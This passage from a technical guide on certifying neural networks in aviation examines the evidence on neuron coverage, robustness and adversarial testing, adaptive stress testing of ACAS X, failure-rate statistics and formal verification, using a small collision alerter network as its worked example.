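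Step 3 poses a more serious problem for aviation. The researchers dropped between 56 and 213 misclassified test images per network because they belonged to no group. This is reasonable when comparing test strategies, but an isolated mistake, unlike anything else the network gets wrong, may be just what someone checking for unintended behaviour wants to find. The count also ignores severity. If the sign reader confuses two taxiway letters and also misses "do not enter" signs, each counts as one fault.

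### Images that no camera would take

Researchers originally validated most coverage criteria with adversarial images, and coverage tends to rise when a test set contains them. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, several studies found that coverage correlated positively with errors on adversarial images, but not significantly with errors on natural images.

Figures in the person-detection study help to explain this, although Pavlitskaya and colleagues use them for another purpose. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds. They tested it on clean images, adversarial copies, and copies with corruptions from a benchmark for driving in poor conditions. The detection score in the table is mean average precision, which is higher when the network finds more of the people and lower when it makes false detections.

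| Test images | Detection score | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.45% | 64.81% |
| Adversarial | 28.71% | 69.27% |
| Corrupted | 25.32% | 63.66% |

The network did worst on the corrupted images, yet those images gave the lowest coverage, slightly below the clean ones. The coverage ranking was the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. If coverage rose because a network was failing, it should have risen here too. More likely, adversarial changes produce unusual activity, which raises coverage whether or not the answer is wrong, while ordinary degradation produces wrong answers from familiar activity. This result comes from one network and one dataset, but an airport camera produces degraded images like these in bad weather.

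Tools that alter images at random can also raise coverage by making an image meaningless, which leaves no correct answer to test against. Pavlitskaya and colleagues therefore ran each altered image through an acceptance test that they adapted from DeepHunter, and discarded images that had changed too much. They note that mild changes keep the image recognisable but are less likely to expose an error. Their pipeline stretches and crops each image after the acceptance test, so the test does not check the final version.

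### Coverage or gradients as a guide to the search

Testers can also search for failing inputs without coverage, using the gradient only to increase the network's error. In a 2020 paper, Yan and colleagues found that DeepHunter, which is guided by coverage, exposed fewer defects than PGD, a gradient method of this kind.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended that work. It used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT (higher-resolution satellite images), and networks with between about 3,000 and 34 million parameters. Besides PGD, which takes many small steps, it included FGSM, which takes one and needs less computation. The networks again misclassified tests produced by the gradient methods significantly more often (p < 0.001).

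DeepHunter can rotate, blur and shift images, which gradient methods can't. To test whether these changes made it perform worse, Yang and colleagues compared a version that could only adjust pixel values, brightness and contrast with one that could only rotate, blur and make similar changes. The two did about equally well (p = 0.45), so the choice of changes does not seem to explain DeepHunter's weaker performance.

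Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly in a 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to Yang and colleagues, the paper added a term to PGD that rewarded higher neuron coverage and changed nothing else, and PGD became worse at finding adversarial examples. This isolates the effect of coverage better than comparing DeepHunter with PGD, which differ in much more than their use of coverage.

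These results are counts of failures, though, and a gradient method may find the same weakness many times. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the two approaches find different things. When they retrained networks on gradient-based tests, accuracy on DeepHunter's tests fell (p = 0.024). The result held when they restricted DeepHunter to pixel changes, which gradient methods also make.

The alerter shows how this can happen. Suppose a gradient search starts from test A, at (0.1, 0.8), and looks for an input in R1's region that silences the alert. Because h2 is off, raising x1 and lowering x2 reduces the score fastest. The search moves to (0.2, 0.7) and then to (0.3, 0.6), in the corner of the region, where it gets stuck with the alert still on. The coverage search described earlier started from the same test but was set up to switch h2 on, and with a threshold of 0.2 it reached the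 failing input.

Starting from test C, at (0.25, 0.8), the outcome is reversed. Both neurons are already on, so a coverage search with a threshold of 0 has no neurons left to activate. The gradient now points towards the fault, and raising each input by 0.05 gives (0.3, 0.85), where y = −0.1 and the alerter is wrongly silent.

Using both methods would therefore be sensible, but the experiments don't show that coverage is the reason DeepHunter found different defects. Yang and colleagues did not test a version that made the same random changes without using coverage, and such a version might have found the same defects.

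### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

If tests that raise coverage are especially informative, a network should gain more from retraining on them than on other failing tests. (Retraining is also a way of repairing a known fault, which is a separate matter.)

Dong and colleagues compared the change in coverage with the change in robustness across their retrained networks. The only significant correlation was negative, for top-*k* coverage on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug because the optimiser can produce what is effectively a new network.

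Yang and colleagues sorted the misclassified images that DeepHunter generated by whether they raised coverage, and retrained networks on each group. The differences were not significant on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. They also retrained a network on a series of datasets with increasing coverage, and none of the quality measures improved steadily. These results don't rule out a small benefit, because a non-significant difference does not show that the two groups are equally useful, and a noisy measure can improve overall without improving at every step.

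The person-detection study has the most practical design. Pavlitskaya and colleagues set aside 5,000 images, altered samples of them, and counted an altered image as a bug if the detection score fell to at most 60% of its original value (30% in a stricter version). In most runs, a bug also had to raise coverage. They then added the bugs to the detector's training data and retrained it. The table gives the average improvement relative to the original network's score.

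| Bugs came from | Tested on | Bugs had to raise coverage | No coverage condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean images | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial changes | Clean images | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.93% | 36.38% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.50% | 67.19% |

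Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition added no visible benefit. The results don't show that coverage did harm, although the right-hand column is higher in five of the six rows. That column averages only two networks, and in the third row those two improved by 58% and 69%, so the gap between the columns is well within the noise. The condition also puts coverage at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of the tests, because images are less likely to qualify when they must meet an extra requirement, and the same sample therefore yields fewer bugs to train on. This is the same problem as with test-set size, except that it affects the training data.

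### The case for coverage

Supporters of neuron coverage can point to earlier positive results. Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, who tested networks for self-driving cars and found that neuron coverage changes with the state of the network. They also cite DeepGauge, whose criteria detected errors from adversarial attacks. These results show that coverage reflects differences in network activity, but critics argue that unusual activity and wrong answers often don't coincide.

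Supporters of coverage criteria also reply that the critics mostly tested the oldest ones. That is true of the experiments above, none of which included critical decision paths or NeuraL Coverage. A newer criterion could track faults better, but its supporters would have to show this on natural images and with test sets of equal size.

A stronger reply draws on conventional software, where coverage has a similar record. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Inozemtseva and Holmes, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Aviation still requires structural coverage because it reveals untested code, not because it predicts how many faults a test set will find. On this view, aviation never relied on the claim that the correlation experiments refute.

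I think this reply is right about what the experiments test, but it helps only if an engineer can find out why a neuron is uncovered.

### Which aims of traditional coverage survive

Ashmore and Banks (2021) address that problem in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*. Both work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Ashmore helped design the MC/DC-style criteria, so he had no obvious reason to be hostile. They list what makes coverage work for conventional software and conclude that none of it applies to neural networks.

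| Conventional software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| There is a complete set of requirements | Networks solve open problems, for which nobody has complete, unambiguous and verifiable requirements |
| Engineers can break requirements down into smaller ones | They can do so to some extent, but not to a level from which a programmer could write code |
| Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code | The link between neuron activity and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood |
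| Tools can measure coverage efficiently | Highly optimised hardware may not give access to individual neurons |

The first row is too sweeping for a network like the alerter, which has precise requirements for part of its inputs. The third row most weakens the case for coverage, because an engineer who finds an inactive neuron in a large network usually can't say what it is for. The last row means that a developer may have to measure coverage on a workstation copy of the network and then show that the airborne version behaves the same way.

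According to Ashmore and Banks, requirements-based testing with coverage aims to show that the software satisfies its requirements and that the requirements account for everything the software does. Both aims can be partly met for neural networks, but mostly by methods other than this kind of testing. For the first aim, they list work on adversarial robustness, disciplined specification, methods that propagate whole ranges of inputs through a network, and training that builds in logical constraints.

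The second aim concerns unintended behaviour. Here they suggest testing across the input, operational, failure and adversarial domains, and looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network by an attacker. They also mention tools that infer a network's properties automatically. For the alerter, such a tool might infer that when both neurons are on, the alerter is silent whenever 2·x1 + x2 is at least 1.4. An engineer who compared that rule with R1 would see the conflict at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1. This reverses the usual order of work, since the engineer starts from what the network does and asks whether a requirement calls for it.

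Aviation researchers have since taken up the detection of unintended behaviour as a separate subject. Späth and Daw addressed it at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2024, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, mention detection before deployment in their review of work on assurance. They study two small collision avoidance networks that replace a lookup table, and they compare network and table at every point of the table's grid instead of sampling. A developer who can do that does not need neuron coverage to choose tests, although agreement at the grid points does not guarantee agreement for the inputs between them.

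### Using a coverage score

The safest use of a coverage score is to show what the tests have not exercised. The first two tests of the alerter, at (0.1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2), reached 100% structural coverage, but their neuron coverage is only 50% because h2 is off in both. This gap in the tests exists whether or not coverage correlates with faults. An engineer who asked what h2 does would soon find its weight of −3. Full neuron coverage doesn't rule out faults, however, since tests A and B bring it to 100% and still miss the fault.

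Ashmore and Banks propose five further uses, and the experiments bear on several of them:

- **Comparing training data with independent verification data.** If the training data take a neuron up to 0.9 and the verification data never take it above 0.4, the verification has missed activity that the network learned to produce. The comparison is only fair with the same criterion and settings and with data sets of similar size.
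- **Deciding whether to collect more training data.** New images that produce no new activity may add little. Geometric diversity is an alternative that needs no access to the network. It is no substitute for coverage, though, because the two measure different things: Aghababaeyan and colleagues found significant positive correlations between them in only 13 of 175 comparisons.
- **Generating extra training inputs.** Failing tests make useful training data, but the retraining experiments give no reason to prefer the ones that raise coverage.
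- **Choosing between networks that perform equally well.** The proposal is to take the better-covered network. The results of Dong and colleagues are against it, because networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.
- **Monitoring the network in service.** A monitor could compare activity in flight with activity recorded during testing. This depends on how reliably unusual activity signals trouble, and the person detector's familiar-looking activity on corrupted images is a warning.

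No experiment so far supports reading a coverage score as the share of faults found, or treating a particular score as the point at which testing can stop. An applicant also cannot offer neuron coverage in place of structural coverage and expect it to carry the same weight. Reporting the gaps is more useful than reporting the percentage, because it gives a reviewer details to check. These include which neurons or combinations the tests never reached, the settings and number of tests used, and what the engineers found when they investigated.

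## Testing robustness and searching for failures

A tester can also look for faults without measuring neurons, by changing the inputs and checking whether the output goes wrong. Applying disturbances as strong as those in flight shows how often the network fails under them. Searching for the most harmful change within set limits can expose failures too rare to find by chance.

Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* compares NASA's tools with EASA's draft objectives, one of which (LM-11) calls for analysing the trained model's robustness or stability. According to EASA's *MLEAP* summary, ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both, so a reviewer needs to check whether a robustness report covers ordinary variation in the inputs, adverse inputs or both.

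### Disturbances that can occur in flight

Testing with realistic disturbances takes five steps:

1. List the disturbances that the sensor and its surroundings can produce.
2. Set the size of each from measurements of the sensor.
3. Decide what counts as a pass before running anything.
4. Run the network on disturbed copies of the test inputs, at several strengths and in combination.
5. Investigate the failures and pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, make this link part of the development process.

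For the sign-reading network, the first two steps might produce a table like this:

| Disturbance | How to produce it | Where its size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add random values to the pixels | Repeated photographs of a still scene with the same camera |
| Blur | Smooth the image | Focus tolerance and vibration measurements |
| Glare | Brighten part of the image, or photograph towards a low sun | Sun heights and headings in the ODD |
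| Rain | Render drops and streaks, or spray the lens | Rain rates in the ODD |
| Dirt on the lens | Overlay photographs of dirt | Lenses from aircraft due for cleaning |
| Calibration error | Shift or rotate the image slightly | Alignment tolerance in the maintenance manual |

If the disturbances are too small, passing the tests means little. If they are too large, the tests produce failures that no flight would.

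*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) shows how to justify the sizes of the disturbances used in testing. The paper tests a landing system in which a network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. For camera roll, one of the disturbances, it links angles of up to 5° with crosswinds and light turbulence, 10° to 15° with heavy turbulence and tight approaches, and 20° to 30° with extreme conditions such as severe wind shear. The range stops at 30° because airliners rarely bank more than that in normal operation.

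Their pass criterion is much harder to defend. An image passes if the calculated position is within 1,000 metres of the true one, yet some images show the runway from less than 2,600 metres away. A system that met this criterion could still be useless for landing. The median error was about 200 metres even on undisturbed images, so many of them would have failed a strict criterion.

### Runway detection in degraded images

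In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report error rates for a small network that draws a box around the runway. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not in its training data. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match the correct one. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least 70% of the total area they cover, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

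The network was wrong on 20.2% of the undisturbed images. Dario and colleagues then applied five standard corruptions at three strengths each:

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Excess brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

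The strengths in the table come from a general image benchmark, not an aircraft camera, so "large" noise may be far worse than a working camera ever produces. The table therefore doesn't show that noise endangers landings more than fog does. An applicant would have to measure the camera's noise and find where it falls on this scale.

How a failure is classified also depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which for this network excludes fog and rain. A miss in fog falls outside the ODD, and the system might only have to recognise the fog and hand over to the pilot. A miss caused by camera noise on a clear day is an error in the conditions the developers built the network for.

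About a fifth of the test images lie outside the approach path permitted by the ODD. The published error rate is 22% on those images and almost 20% on the rest, so images from outside the ODD don't explain the overall rate of 20.2%.

Fog has a much greater effect when the object is a small drone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the lightest fog caused about a third of the total loss in detection score, and moderate fog brought the loss to over 90%. Testing at several fog strengths shows how little fog is enough to impair detection, which tests in only clear air and dense fog would miss.

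*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) breaks down the loss in detection performance by type of error. As the fog thickened, the share of drones that the network found fell much faster than the share of its detections that were correct. The main failure was therefore missing drones, which is more dangerous for collision avoidance than false detections.

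All of these numbers depend on where the images come from. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway datasets, studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the ODD in detail. An error rate measured on images from one simulator may not hold for images from another, let alone for photographs.

### Searching with the gradient

A gradient search looks for the worst change within a limit instead of sampling typical ones. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

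1. Start from an input with a known correct output.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each input.
3. Move every input by the full allowance, in whichever direction makes the score worse.
4. Run the network on the result.

Suppose sensor error can shift each of the alerter's inputs by up to 0.15, and an attack starts from test A at (0.1, 0.8). Every point within that allowance lies inside R1's region, so the expected output is always an alert. As in the earlier gradient search from A, h2 is off and the score is x2 − x1 − 0.2, so the search raises x1 and lowers x2. It steps to (0.25, 0.65), where y = 0.2 and the network still alerts. Because the attack failed, a tester might record the alerter as robust around A.

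The point (0.25, 0.95) is just as far from A. There h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.2, so y = −0.1 and the alerter is silent, which breaks R1. At A, h2 is off, so the gradient there contains no information about h2, however large its weight.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps, ends at the same harmless corner because the sum of the two inputs stays at 0.9 and h2 requires a sum above 1.

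Starting from several random points inside the allowance works much better. If h2 is on at the starting point, the gradient points towards higher values of both inputs, and repeated steps lead to (0.25, 0.95). h2 is on at 27% of the possible starting points (distances below 0 are impossible), so ten random starts would have about a 96% chance of finding the fault. Testing all four corners of the allowance would be certain to find it, but the sign reader has far too many inputs for that.

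An attack that finds no failure therefore shows only that one search, from one set of starting points, found none. Theau and Ducoffe saw the same problem in the landing system. They compared three ways of finding the worst combination of roll and contrast on 100 images: an automatic version of PGD, random search, and GeoRobust, a tool that uses no gradients. GeoRobust divides the range of disturbances into rectangles, tests the centre of each, and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case.

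| | Gradient search | GeoRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Roll only | No better than random search | Found the most failures at every size of roll |
| Roll up to 10° and contrast from 0.7 to 1.4 | Median error levelled off at about 500 m | Median error passed 1,000 m within two seconds |
| Roll needed to make 90% of images fail | At most distances, not reached even at 45° | About 15° close to the runway, about 30° further out |

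A tester who used only the gradient search would have concluded that the system withstood 45° of roll at most distances. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the difference to the many local peaks in the error, where a gradient search gets stuck. Part of the difference may instead come from the differentiable solver they substituted for the usual geometric one in order to obtain a gradient. The two solvers differ most when the network's corner positions are far off, which is where the failures occur.

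GeoRobust narrowed the search to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds, and the paper treats the rest as safe. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because the underlying algorithm can return to a region it has set aside, and its guarantee of finding the worst case holds only for an unlimited number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the error changes without jumps, yet the experiment assigns a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to detect the runway.

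### Deliberate attacks

Gradient methods are good at producing adversarial examples for images because every pixel can contribute. If a score is roughly linear, an FGSM step changes it by

size of the step × sum of the absolute gradients over all inputs

In the alerter this is 0.15 × (1 + 1) = 0.3, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose each of the sign reader's 49,152 inputs has a gradient of 0.01 and changes by only 0.001. If all the changes push the score in the harmful direction, it shifts by about 0.49. If each change is up or down at random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is about 0.002, less than 1/200 of the shift from the coordinated attack.

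A model's performance under random noise is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack, and vice versa. Adversarial patches, which are patterns placed on or near an object, show the same difference. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) digitally inserted patches into overhead images to hide aircraft from detection networks, and found that optimised patches had a much larger effect than noise patches of similar size.

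It is less certain whether such patches work in the physical world. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports falls in average precision of up to 87.86% when the attacker knows the network and 85.48% when the attacker does not, and describes successful trials with scale models. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that its printed patches completely failed to cause errors, but stresses that this does not rule out other attacks. None of the three studies used a camera on an aircraft to look for runways, signs or traffic.

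In certification, the main question about an attack is who could carry it out. Someone could stick a patch on an airport sign, but changing single pixels inside an aircraft's camera system requires access that conventional security should prevent. Brat's summary shows that EASA's draft guidance lists information security requirements separately from safety requirements. An applicant would treat the patch as a security threat, assess who could place it, and test the network against it if the threat is credible.

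Attack methods are useful even without an attacker because they search for worst cases. The result is relevant to safety only if the disturbance could occur naturally. Theau and Ducoffe ensure this by searching over roll and contrast instead of individual pixels. Sensor noise could almost never produce a pattern of 49,152 coordinated changes, but such a pattern may point to a weakness that ordinary conditions can also trigger.

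### Metamorphic testing

Many inputs have no expected result, because no requirement covers them and nobody has labelled them. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how two outputs relate to each other:

1. Write down a relation that must hold between outputs when the input changes in a known way.
2. Run the network on an existing input.
3. Change the input as the relation describes, and run the network again.
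4. Report a failure if the two outputs break the relation.

For the alerter, a sensible relation is that a faster approach at the same distance must never cancel an alert. At distance x1 = 0.35 and approach speed x2 = 0.6, the score is 0.05 and the network alerts. When x2 rises to 0.9, the score falls to −0.4 and the network does not alert. Checking the relation exposes this unintended behaviour, which requirements-based tests could not have caught because neither R1 nor R2 covers a distance of 0.35.

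The wording of a relation matters, as it does for requirements. Raising x2 from its value of 0.8 in test A to 1 lowers the score but leaves the alert on, so the relation holds. A relation that forbade any fall in the score would have failed.

Metamorphic relations for images often come from geometry. Rolling the camera changes the image but not the aircraft's position, so a landing system should calculate the same position before and after the roll. Metamorphic tests can miss faults because two wrong outputs can still satisfy a relation. An alerter that never alerts satisfies the relation about closing speed, so these tests can only supplement tests that check outputs against expected results.

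### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far change one input at a time, but a collision takes many seconds to develop, and the network's advice affects what happens next. Flight tests can cover only a few encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developmental test flights follow scripts that keep the aircraft safely apart, and are not intended to show that the system meets its safety requirements. Random simulation can cover millions of encounters, but if failures are very rare, nearly all the simulation time goes to encounters that end safely.

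Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and its use on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. It works as follows:

1. Start a simulated encounter from a fixed position.
2. At each time step, choose a disturbance, such as a turn or a change in climb rate that a pilot makes unprompted.
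3. Let the simulator work out the next positions and any advice from the system under test.
4. When the encounter ends, give it a score, use the score to improve the choice of disturbances, and start again.

The score has two parts:

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + *R* if the encounter ends in a failure, or − *d* if it does not

Here *R* is a fixed bonus and *d* is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The miss distance guides the search towards a failure. Once the search has found a failure, only the first part can improve. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search then looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

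For example, suppose another aircraft starts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.75 and comes 0.1 closer in each of two steps. At each step its closing speed rises by 0.1 with probability 0.1, stays the same with probability 0.8, or falls by 0.1 with probability 0.1. At the end x1 is 0.3, and R1 requires an alert. If the speed has not changed, y = 0.1 and the alerter works. If it has risen once, y = −0.1 and the alerter fails. The alerter also fails if the speed rises twice, but that sequence has a probability of 0.01, while each sequence with one rise and one steady step has a probability of 0.08. The search would return one of the more likely sequences, and the engineers would learn that a modest acceleration is enough to make the alerter fail.

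Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They got round this by letting the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. To decide which seed to try next, the search builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and picks the branch with the highest value of

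average result + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to that point in the encounter, *n* is the number of times the search has tried this branch, and *c* is a constant. The second term gives rarely tried branches another chance.

A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

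The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search steers each encounter towards a near mid-air collision. When a later prototype of ACAS X went through about six million random encounters from the same traffic model, near mid-air collisions occurred in only about one in 5,700.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so the advice steered them back towards each other. Others required a pilot to act against the advice or to climb suddenly into the other aircraft's path, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely unlikely in practice. In one rare but important case, the system instructed three aircraft to keep to the same vertical rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages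 from the other two. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The likelihoods are only as accurate as the simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors are perfect and that pilots always comply after a fixed delay, and they left out the early warnings that would make a sudden climb towards traffic less likely. If a search finds no failure, there may be none from that starting position, or the search may have missed one.

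ACAS X is not a neural network, so these results show that the method works on a complex avionics system but not that it works equally well on a learned one. However, the method does not depend on how the system works internally. NASA's AdaStress tool, which Brat describes, applies it to systems with and without machine learning, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. *AutoODD* (2025) uses a different kind of search on AirTrack, a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. AutoODD looks for combinations of weather, lighting and background that cause failures, and uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next combination.

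A variant called differential adaptive stress testing looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Two simulators run on the same seeds, and the score rewards a failure in the first and a wide miss in the second. Across 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and the older system did not, and 39 in which only the older system failed. The same comparison would suit a retrained network and its predecessor, because an improvement in the average can hide new failures.

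### What a failure rate supports

Suppose a network passes *n* independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Fifty clean flight encounters would support a bound of about 6%, and a bound of one failure in a million would require three million clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. For very small samples, such as MLEAP's three test images of lightning strikes, only the exact formula works.

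The tests have to be independent, but images often aren't. Brat points out that video frames taken close together are so alike that they lead to large overconfidence in a network's accuracy. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in a 100-second approach. If the network handles all of them correctly, the estimated upper limit on its failure rate is 3/*n*, or 0.1%, but all the frames come from one approach to one runway.

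The same caution applies to the runway detector's error rate of 20.2%. If all 2,212 images were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way. But there are about 28 images of each runway, and Dario and colleagues kept each runway's images together when they divided up their training data because the images were so similar. If the detector's result were the same for every image of a given runway, the sample would contain only 79 independent cases, and the margin would be about 9 points.

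The bound is also valid only for the distribution that the tests came from. Passing 300 tests drawn from R1's region would limit failures to 1% of that region. The alerter's fault takes up a twelfth of the region, so at least one of those tests would almost certainly have failed. But the alerter could easily pass 300 tests drawn from ordinary traffic, where close aircraft at top speed are rare. The 1% bound would then be true of ordinary traffic but would not limit failures in the approaches that matter most. For this reason, Cima and colleagues consider it essential to any performance guarantee to check that inputs in service match the distribution identified during development.

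Two common practices invalidate the bound. One is counting the runs of a search as random tests, even though the search chooses its inputs. The other is correcting the network after a failure and retesting it on the same inputs until it passes, when a corrected network needs new tests. Cima and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds unless developers carefully control any evaluation of several models on one test set.

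Small faults can exist even when a bound is valid. Within 0.15 of test A, the alerter is silent for only 1 in 120 of the possible inputs. A hundred random tests in that region would miss the fault 43% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability would take about 360. A fault a tenth of that size would take ten times as many. Showing that every input within the allowance is safe would require a proof of local robustness, because no number of random tests can show this.

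## Proving that a behaviour cannot occur

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a region, not just the inputs that were tested. If the statement is false, most tools return a counterexample, a specific input for which the statement fails.

### Writing the property down

A property has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The alerter's requirements already have this form:

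| Property | Input region | Output condition |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | x1 from 0 to 0.3, x2 from 0.6 to 1 | y above 0 |
| R2 | x1 from 0.5 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | y at most 0 |
| Local robustness at test A | x1 from 0 to 0.25, x2 from 0.65 to 0.95 | y above 0, as at A |

Local robustness is the special case in which the region surrounds one input and the answer must stay the same throughout. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within δ of it in each coordinate. The third row uses δ = 0.15, with the region cut off at x1 = 0.

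Local robustness can be checked without a written requirement, which makes it popular for images, but it doesn't establish that the output is correct. For example, the alerter is wrongly silent at (0.3, 0.95), yet it is locally robust there because it is also silent at every input within 0.03 of that point in the ODD.

Some properties compare two runs of the network. For example, "the score never falls as closing speed rises" compares two inputs with the same distance but different speeds. A tool can check this property by combining two copies of the network and searching for a pair of inputs that violates it. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check robustness for all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of neurons and the search is no longer limited to a small region of inputs.

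Until recently, the standard file format for properties had no direct way to express such comparisons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a new version of the format can express them directly, and that the competition now includes a set of 50 problems on monotonicity in collision avoidance networks.

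### Bounding the output

The simplest way to prove a property is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For R2, x2 − x1 is never above 0, so h1 is always 0. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. The score is therefore between −1.7 and −0.2, so the alerter is silent for every input R2 covers, which proves R2.

The same method applied to R1 gives:

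- x2 − x1 is between 0.3 and 1, and so is h1.
- x1 + x2 − 1 is between −0.4 and 0.3, so h2 is between 0 and 0.3.
- y is at least 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.8 and at most 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

R1 requires y to be above 0, so a range from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't show whether R1 holds. The lower bound is also too low. It combines the smallest h1, which occurs at (0.3, 0.6), with the largest h2, which occurs at (0.3, 1), but a single input can't be at both points.

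A tool can get a tighter bound by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. In R1's region h1 is always on, so it equals x2 − x1 exactly. The neuron h2 can be on or off, so its graph has a bend, but it never rises above the straight line between its two ends. That line is (3/7)·(x1 + x2 − 0.6). Substituting it for h2 gives

y ≥ (4 − 16·x1 − 2·x2) / 7

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.3, 1), where it equals −0.4. Running the network on that input also gives −0.4, so the bound is exact and the input is a counterexample.

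The lines rarely fit this well in a large network, because every layer adds some error. The tool α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. It won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026 (Ladner and colleagues; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

### Splitting on a neuron

If the bounds leave a property undecided, a tool can divide the problem into cases, each fixing a ReLU neuron as on or off. The neuron is linear in either state. For R1, the tool only needs to split on h2.

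For inputs that leave h2 off, the score is x2 − x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.1 everywhere in R1's region. This proves R1 for all these inputs.

When **h2 is on**, the score is 2.8 − 4·x1 − 2·x2. It falls as either input rises, so its minimum is −0.4, at the earlier counterexample (0.3, 1).

The second formula also gives the exact extent of the fault. The score is 0 or less wherever 2·x1 + x2 is at least 1.4, and within R1's region those inputs form a triangle with corners at (0.2, 1), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 1). Its area is 0.01, one twelfth of the region. Tests can find points in this triangle, but the split shows that R1 fails nowhere else.

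The formula also shows how robust test A is. The worst input within δ of A is the corner (0.1 + δ, 0.8 + δ), where the score is 0.8 − 6·δ. The alert therefore stays on for any δ below 2/15, or about 0.133. The attacks on A allowed changes of up to 0.15, slightly above this limit, so there was a failure within range, but the single-step attack missed it.

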